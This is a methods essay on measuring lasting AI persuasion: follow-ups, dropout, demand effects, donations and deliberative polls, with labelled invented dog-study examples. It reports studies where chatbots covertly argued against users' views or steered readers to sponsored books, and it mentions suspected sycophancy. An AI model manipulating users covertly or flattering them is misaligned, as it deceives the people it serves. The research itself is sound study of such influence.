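Persuasion effects are harder to measure after a longer wait, because they can shrink and fewer participants return. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect after several months was about a seventh of its original size (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points). Measuring an effect that small with the same relative precision takes nearly 50 times as many people. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought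 the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, so the follow-up provided no evidence that people had considered its arguments less carefully.

More than one follow-up helps, because two measurements can't show the shape of the decline. If an effect falls from 10 points to 4 in a month, it may be losing 60% of what remains every month, which would leave it below 1 point after three months. Or it may have lost its superficial part at once and stay at 4. The best date for the last follow-up depends on what the researchers want to know. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, two months before the 2024 US election.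 Similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points in 2025. The obvious test of those effects is whether they last until polling day, but a moral verdict, such as one about dogs, has no equivalent date.

A study that runs for weeks doesn't necessarily measure how long influence lasts. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (equal to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question), while the single open conversation shifted them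 by 0.36 (21 percentage points).

This experiment measured how influence accumulates in ordinary use, where people seldom sit through a prepared argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. The same caution applies to the dog study. Most of a person's chats have nothing to do with her dog, so ten minutes of concentrated argument may have a much larger effect than a year of normal use.

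### Asking both groups on the same dates

To know how much influence remains, researchers must also question the unexposed group again. In another invented version of the dog study, 40% of people agree with the AI verdict at the start. Just after the chats, agreement is 60% in the AI group and 42% in the unexposed group. Three months later, it is 58% and 52%, because a television series about lonely pets has changed minds in both groups.

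AI influence just after the chats = 60 − 42 = 18 points

AI influence three months later = 58 − 52 = 6 points

Two-thirds of the AI's influence has gone because other people have caught up, but a researcher who followed only the AI group would see it keep 18 of its 20 extra points and report that the effect had barely faded. Opinion can also move the other way. If the AI group had fallen to 50% and the unexposed group to 32%, the full 18-point gap between the groups would remain, although half of the AI group's gain would seem lost. Researchers have to question both groups on the same dates, because if they questioned one before the series and the other after it, they would mistake the series' effect for the AI's. Teng and colleagues' follow-up shows why the comparison matters, since high ratings also fell for acts that the persuasive chatbot had never discussed.

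Sheen did question the comparison group every time in the kidney study. Its members had written a short paragraph explaining their own view instead of talking to the AI. Among the same people in the AI groups, average support rose from 3.95 at the start to 4.27 after 18 weeks on the nine-point scale, a statistically significant increase. In the comparison group, it went from 3.61 to 3.57. These changes differed by only 0.36 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the AI may have had no lasting effect, although Sheen concludes that it did. The difference between the AI and comparison groups was already no longer statistically significant at seven weeks.

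Among the AI groups, only the one that heard stories was significantly above its starting level at seven weeks. But the differences between groups were no larger than chance would produce, so this is poor evidence that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments.

A comparison condition can also change people's views. Walter's comparison group discussed Ukraine with a chatbot instructed to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. Both groups therefore had the same topic and the experience of chatting, but some of the difference between them could come from the comparison chatbot discouraging people from moderating their views. Walter's follow-up shows that the difference between the groups lasted a month, but it can't show how either group differed from people who had talked to neither chatbot.

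### People who don't come back

Some participants drop out before a follow-up, and those who return may not be typical. Suppose the AI's influence in a dog study has disappeared after three months, so that 50 of the original 100 people in each group would now agree with the verdict and 50 would disagree. In the unexposed group, 60% of those who agree and 60% of those who disagree return. In the AI group, people who disagree remember the chatbot as preachy and are less keen to take another survey.

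| | Agree and return | Disagree and return | Agreement among those who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed group | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 50% |
| AI group | 36 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 60% |

The researchers would report a lasting influence of 10 points when the true figure is zero. Both groups lost 40% of their members, so they could not have detected the error by comparing dropout rates. Dropout can also hide a real effect, for example if the people the AI persuaded are the ones who get bored and leave.

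In Crabtree and colleagues' first session, 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot left before finishing, compared with 1.5% of those who went straight to the questions. A placebo conversation would probably have made these losses more equal, because having a conversation takes more effort than skipping it. Between sessions, the chatbot group lost another 58% and the other group another 56%.

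Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for people's initial warmth towards transgender people and weighted some participants more heavily so that those who remained resembled the original sample. At one week, the raw difference in warmth was 3.8 points. Adjusting for initial warmth alone cut it to 1.6, which suggests that the remaining AI users had felt warmer than the comparison group from the start. Weighting can correct only for what researchers recorded, so if two people gave identical initial answers and one left because the chatbot annoyed her, the one who stayed is a poor substitute for her.

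They also calculated worst-case limits using Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with the higher return rate until the two rates match. It does this in two separate calculations, one removing the people with the highest answers and the other removing those with the lowest. For warmth, the lower limit was −2.0 points just after the chat and −5.8 a week later, so extreme patterns of dropout could explain the whole apparent benefit. The method assumes that the AI doesn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely. In the dog example the AI does both, and because the return rates are equal, the method would remove nobody and leave the false 10 points in place.

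Researchers should try to keep people in the study, for example by paying more for the final survey than for the first and keeping it short. Sheen's last two follow-ups had only one question. Researchers should also report how many people in each group came back, and compare their first answers with those of people who didn't.

### What to ask at the end

A participant who recognises the survey may repeat her old answer because people tend to defend positions they have already taken. She may also remember what the researchers seemed to want. Walter reduced this risk by disguising the follow-up as an unrelated study, with a different researcher's name, a new layout and extra questions on other subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness to researchers is unlikely to explain effects that last for months. Their argument is reasonable, but a disguise takes little effort and also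 works for shorter waits.

The follow-up should also repeat the question about confidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, and finds no sign that the AI could raise it. A dog owner might likewise keep her verdict but hold it less firmly.

Asking people what they remember can also help. In Sheen's second study, which covered free trade as well as kidneys, participants answered questions about the conversation a week later. Those who remembered it vividly had changed their attitudes more, but those who accurately recalled the argument had not. This suggests that the change didn't depend on remembering the chatbot's argument, though a conversation may be more memorable because it changed someone's mind.

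Agreement may last only because nobody has challenged it. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories, later corrections reversed the effect. Researchers can build a similar challenge into the final survey by showing people the best opposing case just before the last question. For the dog verdict, supporters of the opposite view could choose that case, which might describe dogs that sleep contentedly until their owners come home and owners who can't afford to work fewer hours.

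The researchers should show this case to a random half of each group and give the other half an unrelated text of the same length. These are invented results for the version in which the AI's influence had shrunk to 6 points:

| Three months later | Unexposed group | AI group | AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 52% | 58% | 6 points |
| Best opposing case | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

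Here the AI's remaining influence disappears once people hear the other side. Agreement falls by 18 points in the AI group, but it also falls by 12 points among people who never heard the AI's argument. Without this unexposed group, the researchers might conclude that the AI had produced 18 points of flimsy agreement. If agreement in the AI group had fallen only to 46%, the group would have kept its 6-point lead after both the delay and the opposing argument. That would be better evidence of endorsement, although the AI would still have caused it.

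Estimating these figures takes a large sample. If 240 people remain in each of the four cells, the 6-point influence has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 15 points. Researchers therefore need to recruit enough people to measure the effect they expect at follow-up, even after some participants drop out.

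## Donations, choices and other behaviour as measures of endorsement

Survey answers can overstate how many people endorse a verdict. A dog owner who still agrees with the AI after three months, and after reading the best case against it, can say so without paying a dog walker or changing her working hours. By the third survey, she can probably also guess which answer the researchers are hoping for. Researchers can instead give people a chance to act on the verdict at some expense or inconvenience, or look at what they do when nobody is asking.

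| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donating from a bonus | People can give part of their payment for taking part to a related cause | They may simply like the charity or want to look generous |
| Games with real payoffs | People divide money with a stranger, or report a private die roll that sets their pay | Games test fairness, trust and honesty but few other moral views |
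| Signing a petition | People add their real name and email address | Someone can think an act is wrong and still oppose the law the petition asks for |
| Recorded purchases | Researchers compare receipts from before and after | Price, taste and the menu also affect what people buy |
| Paying to keep or reverse a choice | People choose, learn something new, and can then switch or take cash | The price may measure how much they like the thing, whatever their reasons |

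The die-roll game can detect lying in a group without identifying the liars. Each person rolls a die in private and earns £1 for every point she reports. Honest reports would average about 3.5, so if a large group averages 4.1, some of its members have probably lied. Researchers could have an AI argue against small lies with one group and chat about holidays with another, then compare the groups' averages. No similar game exists for measuring whether people leave a dog alone.

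### Raising money for Save the Children

In one of their experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus after a text conversation. Participants could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The researchers analysed 2,888 people, randomly assigned to one of three kinds of conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 talked to 1,528 of them about donating, and 18 professional canvassers talked to another 1,019 about it. The remaining 341 chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI.

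The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p (95% confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p). The AI's effect was a little over three times as large. That ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could have been close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, but the 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is well established (11.3p to 18.1p). The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors also gave more. Canvassers usually talk to people aloud, so having to type may have made them less persuasive.

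Donating money is better evidence of commitment than moving a slider. But the 21.3p is AI influence by definition, because similar people who talked about something else donated that much less. A charity that saw only the donations after the AI chats might take them as a sign of how deeply people believed in its work. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either kind of persuader.

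Donations and other sacrifices therefore need the same comparison groups as survey answers. In the dog study, researchers could give each participant £1 to keep or donate to a charity that walks dogs while their owners work. They could then compare donations in the reflection group, the AI group and a group that heard the AI argue for the opposite verdict. The Save the Children experiment had no group in which the AI argued for keeping the money.

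### Signatures from people who already agreed

An AI's effect on whether people act on a verdict can be separate from its effect on whether they come to accept it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, including one to end the suffering of mother pigs. To sign a petition, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, respectively, compared with neutral chats.

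The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, but they produced signatures mainly among existing supporters. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs replicating. If it holds, someone counting signatures would conclude that the AI had persuaded many people of its view of pigs, when it had mostly got existing supporters to act.

The way a chatbot argued also affected opinions and signatures differently. In the second experiment, a chatbot told to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all seven of the strategies tested separately.

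Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinion and its effect on signing, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type (r = 0.05) or across eight persuasion strategies (r = 0.18). These are weak tests. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

Researchers can look for mobilisation in the dog study if they record both judgments and donations. These are invented results after a year:

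| Out of every 100 people | Unexposed group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the verdict and donate | 22 | 28 |
| Agree and keep the money | 33 | 42 |
| Disagree and donate | 8 | 5 |
| Disagree and keep the money | 37 | 25 |

As before, 55% agree in the group without the AI and 70% in the group with it. In both groups, 40% of those who agree also donate (22/55 and 28/70). This could mean that the 15 people the AI won over are as committed as the rest, or that none of those 15 donated and the AI got six more donations from the 55 who would have agreed anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers can compare donations between the two groups only among people who disagreed at the start. If these early opponents agree more often in the AI group but donate no more, their new agreement is not yet backed by money.

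### Keeping a choice or taking the cash

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested a way to find out whether people stand by a choice after learning how someone steered it. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which they had randomly marked as sponsored. With a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did.

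Everyone could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

Before the reveal, between 30% and 39% of people kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the groups did not detectably differ. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because those it had only pressured would have taken the dollar more often. After the reveal, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could be due to chance.

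They call these falls modest, but if about 35% kept the book at first, a fall of 5 points is equivalent to one in seven of them giving it up. The average also includes people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider, so the fall was probably larger among those the chatbot had steered.

The dollar offer also measures something narrower than whether people endorse their choice. Someone may keep a book because it is worth more than $1 to her, even though she would have chosen a different one unaided. In the petition experiments, people could redirect the money they had raised to a charity other than the petition's sponsor, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the sponsor. An AI can therefore influence both what people first choose and whether they stick with it.

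In the dog study, researchers could reveal the AI's instructions to a random half of participants before offering this second choice. Everyone would donate before the reveal and could take the money back afterwards for a 10p fee, which would discourage people from switching on a whim.

### Philosophy classes and lunch receipts

Research on ethics teaching shows how moral argument affects behaviour without a chatbot. There was little of it when Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect on behaviour, but he thought the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion.

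In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) later tested this question with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read and discussed an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, and the others did the same with an argument for giving to charity. Each group also had an optional video. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the first group would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

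The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone would examine their purchases. They later repeated the study with new students, this time comparing them with students outside the three classes (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). The table shows how many purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, contained meat.

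| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, meat argument | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2020 study, charity argument | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2023 study, meat argument | 50.7% | 41.8% |
| 2023 study, no instruction | 52.0% | 53.0% |

Subtracting the change in the comparison group gives a fall of 6.6 percentage points in the first study and 9.9 in the second. Few if any students became vegetarians, and most of the reduction seems to have come from many students buying somewhat less meat.

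Because the students didn't know their lunch purchases were being studied, they couldn't have been trying to please the researchers. But the assignment was only partly random, and the second study had receipts from just 113 of the students who took the classes. The teaching also included more than an argument. In the second study, half of the discussion groups watched a film with factory-farm footage, and meat fell from 51% to 37% of those students' larger purchases. Among students who only read and talked, it fell from 50% to 47%, which chance could explain. When purchases of any price were counted, meat fell from 30% to 25% in this second group, which was barely statistically significant. Argument and discussion may be enough to change what people buy, but the evidence is much stronger for the version with the film.

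In the first study, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students might have been copying them. The second study used mostly non-vegetarians, and meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was vegetarian.

A behavioural measure can also miss a real effect. The first study gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and only a third used it. In both groups, 10% of the students who used the voucher bought a meal without meat. From the voucher data alone, Schwitzgebel and colleagues would have found no sign that the classes changed behaviour. The voucher recorded one free meal per student, while the receipts recorded a median of 26 purchases.

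The charity argument had a less encouraging result. Students read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards, they were less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries (average ratings were −0.33 and 0.04 respectively, on a scale from −3 to 3). They may have reacted against the argument or realised how many of their own pleasures Singer would count as luxuries. The researchers did not record donations, so the study can't show whether the argument changed what anyone gave. The Save the Children experiment doesn't show this either, because its persuaders asked for a small gift to one charity rather than defending a general duty to give.

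### Measuring the wish to please

Demand effects are hardest to rule out when an AI argues openly for a moral view and researchers then ask whether the participant shares it. In an online experiment, 400 Americans rated how bad it would be to harm a chimpanzee and a "digital human", a hypothetical computer simulation of a person that could suffer just as people do. A rating of 100 meant as bad as harming an ordinary human. GPT-4o then argued over four rounds that harming one of the two would be as wrong as harming an ordinary human. Ratings rose from 44 to 57 among people who discussed digital humans and from 84 to 88 among those who discussed chimpanzees.

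At the end, the researchers showed participants their earlier ratings and asked them to revise any that no longer matched their view. This makes the hypothesis easy to guess, and the researchers suspected that demand effects explained some or much of the rise. They compared each change with the change in the same rating among people who had discussed the other being, which removes any general tendency to give higher ratings the second time. It doesn't remove demand effects specific to the being discussed, because someone who has just heard a long case for digital humans knows which of her two ratings the researchers expect to change.

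Researchers can measure this pressure by adding to it on purpose. In the 20-minute dog study, 48% of people who reflected alone agreed with the verdict, compared with 60% of those who talked to the AI. Suppose the researchers also tell some people in each group which answer they expect. These results are invented:

| What participants hear about the researchers' expectations | Reflection group | AI group |
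|---|---|---|
| Most people will say it is wrong | 51% | 62% |
| Nothing | 48% | 60% |
| Most people will say it is acceptable | 46% | 56% |

If an open hint is at least as strong as any unspoken pressure, the share who would agree without pressure lies between 46% and 51% in the reflection group and between 56% and 62% in the AI group. Then:

Smallest AI influence = 56 − 51 = 5 points

Largest AI influence = 62 − 46 = 16 points

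Demand effects could therefore account for up to 7 points of the AI group's 12-point lead. Some people may do the opposite of what a hint suggests, in which case these limits would be wrong.

Anonymity also helps to discourage answers meant to please. In the meat studies, the researchers promised students that neither their teachers nor the researchers would know how any individual had answered, and told them they were free to disagree. The luxury result gives some reassurance that this worked, because students who wanted to please would have moved towards Singer's view, and they did not.

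Behaviour that costs participants money is less open to demand effects than an answer that costs them nothing, but demand effects can still influence it. A person who donates 20p on a researcher's screen, minutes after a conversation about giving, may be doing so to look kind.

### Agreeing without acting, and acting without agreeing

In the 2020 study, students who agreed more strongly that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical bought less meat afterwards, but the correlation was only −0.13. In the replication, 35% of the larger purchases by students who agreed included meat, compared with 50% for students who didn't. Philosophy professors show a wider gap between opinion and behaviour. They were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, yet reported eating it about as often, according to earlier work cited by Schwitzgebel and colleagues.

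The correlation is probably weak partly because the receipts cover only some of what students ate and count a large frappuccino as a vegetarian purchase. It could also be weak because the agreement was shallow, or because people sincerely hold a view but don't live up to it. For example, a dog owner may be convinced that she is doing wrong but be unable to afford a dog walker.

Researchers could separate these explanations by making it cheaper to act. Suppose they offer a random half of owners a large discount on dog walking. The discount raises the share who book from 5% to 30% among owners who agree with the verdict, and from 5% to 12% among those who disagree. The larger increase among those who agree would suggest that cost had kept many of them from booking. If both groups responded equally, the researchers could infer little from owners' stated judgments about what they were prepared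 to do. Owners who agree might also respond more partly because they are fonder of their dogs, so the researchers should compare owners with similar incomes and habits.

People can also comply without endorsing anything. At the end of each discussion in the replication, the teacher left the room and students could draw an anonymous doodle on a shared sheet as a pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% pledged, but the rate ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One teacher saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think pressure from classmates may have played a part. In the questionnaire, 37% of students who said they hadn't pledged still agreed that eating such meat is unethical, while a quarter of those who said they had pledged didn't agree.

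### Verdicts that behaviour can't measure

Some moral verdicts don't call for any action. If an AI persuades an owner that leaving her dog alone is acceptable, she can carry on as before, and so can an owner who thinks it is wrong but does it anyway. Behaviour therefore reveals a new prohibition or duty much better than a new permission. For people who don't own a dog, this behaviour can't reveal either kind of change.

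Other verdicts concern situations that participants will never face. Nobody can harm or spare a digital human, and no researcher can offer a real choice about pushing a man off a bridge. Participants also can't act on their judgments about past wars or a stranger's divorce. People do face decisions about abortion and assisted dying, but few participants will face one during a study, and researchers couldn't ethically arrange for them to.

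A donation or petition can stand in for some of these, but this changes the question. Someone who believes that assisted dying can be right may refuse to sign a petition to legalise it because she worries about pressure on disabled people. Her refusal would be counted as rejecting a view she holds, so her survey answer would be the better measure, despite its faults.

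## Panels that deliberate without AI

Researchers can't use behaviour to measure some verdicts, such as those on assisted dying, but they can look at what people conclude after studying the question and arguing about it with each other. If a panel that never meets the AI moves towards the AI verdict, the AI's persuasive skill can't explain the change. The panel's final view is also better evidence of what people would endorse than the views of people who reflect alone for 20 minutes, because panel members have evidence, opponents and more time.

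Researchers can test for independent convergence by comparing the panel's change of view with the AI's verdict. They can also have other people discuss the same questions with an AI, then check whether those conversations moved opinion in the same direction as the panel's deliberation did.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford in the 1980s, and organisers have since held more than 150 of them. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe how the online version works:

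1. Polling firms recruit a sample that represents the population, and the organisers randomly assign people to deliberate or to join a comparison group.
2. Everyone rates a set of proposals from 0 to 10 before seeing any material.
3. The people who will deliberate receive a balanced briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in random groups of about 5 to 12. Software runs a queue of speakers and gives each of them up to 45 seconds.
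5. Each group writes and ranks questions, which a panel of experts answers in a session for all the groups.
6. Everyone rates the proposals again. The comparison group does nothing except answer the two surveys.

The comparison group matters because answering the same questions twice changes the results. In a 2022 poll on rules for virtual worlds, 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated and 6,101 only answered the surveys. Opinions in the survey-only group became less spread out on 69 of the 71 questions. Variance typically fell by 6.8% in that group, compared with 4.0% among the people who deliberated. Without the comparison group, researchers could easily have concluded that discussion brought people's opinions closer together.

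Goyal and colleagues also measured how often the person in a pair who had supported a proposal more strongly came to support it less strongly than the other. On a typical question, this happened in about 38% of pairs after deliberation and 35% without it, so discussion explains little of this apparent reconsideration.

In a hypothetical study of the dog question, 400 people deliberate in 40 rooms of ten. Agreement that leaving the dog alone is wrong rises from 40% to 62% among those who deliberate, and from 40% to 43% in the survey-only group.

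Effect of deliberation = 62 − 43 = 19 points

The panel's whole rise of 22 points is independent convergence if nobody in it has met the AI's case, and deliberation accounts for 19 of them. But people in the same room hear the same speeches, so 400 members provide less information than 400 people who reflect separately. If ρ is the correlation between the final answers of two people in the same room, then:

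Effective number of people = 400 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × ρ]

With a ρ of 0.1, the panel's estimate is about as precise as one from 211 independent people, and the margin of error around the 62% grows from about 5 points to about 7. Researchers gain more precision by adding rooms than by adding people to each room.

### Six models and four national polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared opinion changes after AI conversations with those already recorded in deliberative polls. It used 65 policy proposals from four American polls, which had 2,460 participants in total.

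| Poll | Members | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room, 2021 | 962 | Climate and energy |
| America in One Room, 2022 | 582 | Voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | How chatbots should behave |

In a preregistered experiment, the researchers then randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

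People who discussed their topic changed their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include the random variation that appears when people answer twice. But the policy conversations changed views significantly more than the travel chats did, and about 44% of the people who had the policy conversations said the AI had changed their views.

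The main finding is that proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). Neither set showed a detectable association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

These p-values mean that chance would seldom produce such an association, but they don't measure how closely the two sets of shifts match. The US set contains only 29 proposals, and with so few, a significant association can be anything from very loose to fairly tight. In a hypothetical example, a correlation of 0.43 across 29 unrelated questions would have a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.69. Hewitt and colleagues point out that random error in both sets of shifts probably makes the association look weaker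 than it is.

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in influence between the six models. Views on emissions targets did vary by model (p = 0.01), but the result was not significant after correcting for the number of topics tested. Participants did rate the models differently, and GPT-5 scored lower than the others on most qualities. The researchers suggest that how a model comes across may have little to do with how it influences people. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed sizeable differences.

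AI conversations and deliberation did differ in their effect on disagreement. In the America in One Room polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, whereas the AI conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). The spread of individual opinions also grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy. An agreeable chatbot may leave out most of the objections that a Republican would hear from Democrats in a deliberative poll.

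### Does a similar shift mean a good influence?

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a blog post about the study, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt ask readers to assume that deliberative polls change opinions mainly through good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. If so, it is reassuring when an AI moves people in similar directions. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning, but they don't want developers to train models to match the polls as closely as possible. They accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

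A high correlation can also hide a consistent bias. These are invented average shifts on the same ten-point scale:

| | After deliberation | After AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | +1 | +2 |
| Second proposal | 0 | +1 |
| Third proposal | −1 | 0 |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, but the change in support for every proposal is one point higher with the AI than with deliberation. The AI increases support for the second proposal, which deliberation doesn't, and keeps support for the third from falling. Researchers should therefore report the average difference between the columns as well as the correlation.

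Hewitt and colleagues also conclude from the travel group that independent thinking can't explain the similarity, but a placebo conversation can't test this. If people who wrote about the proposals on their own had shifted in the same way, much of the similarity could have come from thinking about the question, which the AI merely prompted. The travel group was also a third as large as the other group, so its average shifts were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

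It is also hard to apply the study's results to moral verdicts. Whether the US should build offshore wind farms faster depends heavily on costs and engineering, which a briefing and a chatbot can both explain, so people may move in the same direction simply because they have learned the same facts. A few of the proposals are closer to moral questions, such as whether people may use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person, but the study can't show whether the association holds for questions like the one about the dog, on which people can know all the facts and still disagree.

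The polls and the conversations also took place roughly two to six years apart. When the 2019 poll asked about giving every adult $1,000 a month, Americans had not yet received cash payments from the government during the pandemic. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other subjects on which the relevant information had changed too much. But starting opinions may have changed on the remaining subjects too, and a proposal that is already popular has less room to gain support.

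Finally, the models may have learned from the polls. Stanford published reports on its polls before companies trained these models, so a chatbot could have learned the results or the briefings' arguments. Even a model that never saw the reports probably learned from many of the same experts and articles as the people who wrote the briefings, and its agreement with the panel would then come partly from these shared sources. Researchers can rule out copying by running a new poll and keeping its results private until the AI conversations are over, but they can't easily rule out the effect of shared sources.

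### How panel members influence each other

Even without AI, panel members can influence one another, which can make a panel a poor guide to what people would conclude for themselves. Goyal and colleagues looked for this influence in a 2021 poll of 617 people from American colleges. They used language models to score 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions as opposing the proposal being discussed (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' support for the proposal rose by 1.60 points more on a ten-point scale.

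Some of that link must arise because people who are coming round to a proposal speak in its favour. But the link also appeared, at 1.19 points, among people who said nothing about the proposal. The organisers had assigned people to rooms at random, so it is hard to explain why silent members would move with the speakers unless the discussion influenced them. The organisers didn't experimentally vary what people said, but the result suggests that the same dog owner could reach different verdicts in different rooms.

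That influence could still be good if people were responding to reasons. The link was stronger in rooms whose statements scored higher for justification, and Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that members respond to well-reasoned arguments. But their justification score measured whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story about one dog would score well even if it was a poor reason for a general verdict.

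People can also influence each other without giving reasons. In the experiment behind *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2,159 people judged everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether someone was wrong to hide their wealth from a partner. Some then learned what share of Reddit users agreed with them, but saw none of the users' arguments. In this group, people changed their verdict or became less confident in it in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in the comparison group. The rate was 27.3% when people learned they were in the minority and 7.9% when they learned they were in the majority.

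These were immediate reactions to a summary of strangers' opinions, and most people held firm. In a room of ten, the others have faces or at least voices, which might increase the pressure. Suppose that learning how the panel is split makes 10% of the minority and 3% of the majority change sides. In the dog panel, 40% agree with the AI verdict at the start:

Agreement after seeing the split = 40 − (0.10 × 40) + (0.03 × 60) = 37.8%

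Conformity alone would pull this panel away from the AI verdict and could hide some of the panel's convergence. If 60% had agreed with the verdict at the start, conformity would have raised agreement to 62.2% and made it look as though the AI had anticipated people's considered view. Organisers can reduce the problem by collecting opening views privately and avoiding a show of hands. Deliberative polls already survey participants individually at the end instead of asking each group for a joint verdict.

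The people who write the briefing influence every room at once, so adding rooms doesn't average out their bias. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what the material includes and that no choice is perfectly neutral. For the dog question, a briefing could open with research on distress in dogs or with the finances of people who work full time. Researchers could have two teams with opposing views write separate briefings and give each briefing to half the rooms. If one half ends at 70% agreement and the other at 54%, the average is still 62%, but much of the panel's view depends on the briefing.

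The same test provides a standard for judging the AI. Kroner Dale and colleagues admit they have to assume that another random sample wouldn't have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. If two panels on the same questions differ from each other as much as the AI conversations differ from either panel, the polls vary too much to show that the AI's influence is unusual.

### AI at home and AI in the room

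Many panels meet several times, and members can ask a chatbot about the subject between sessions. Contamination is harder to correct here than in an experiment on individuals, because one member can repeat the chatbot's argument to everyone else. If 13% of members use AI, the rate that Cruces and colleagues estimated in their Argentine comparison group, the chance that a ten-person room contains at least one of them is:

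1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 75%

If members are assigned to rooms at random, researchers can partly check whether AI influenced the discussions. They can ask members privately whether they consulted AI, then look only at the non-users, whose chance of sharing a room with an AI user was random. If non-users who shared a room with an AI user moved further towards the AI verdict than other non-users, the AI's arguments probably spread through the discussion. Organisers could keep AI out of the discussions altogether by holding the whole panel on a single supervised day.

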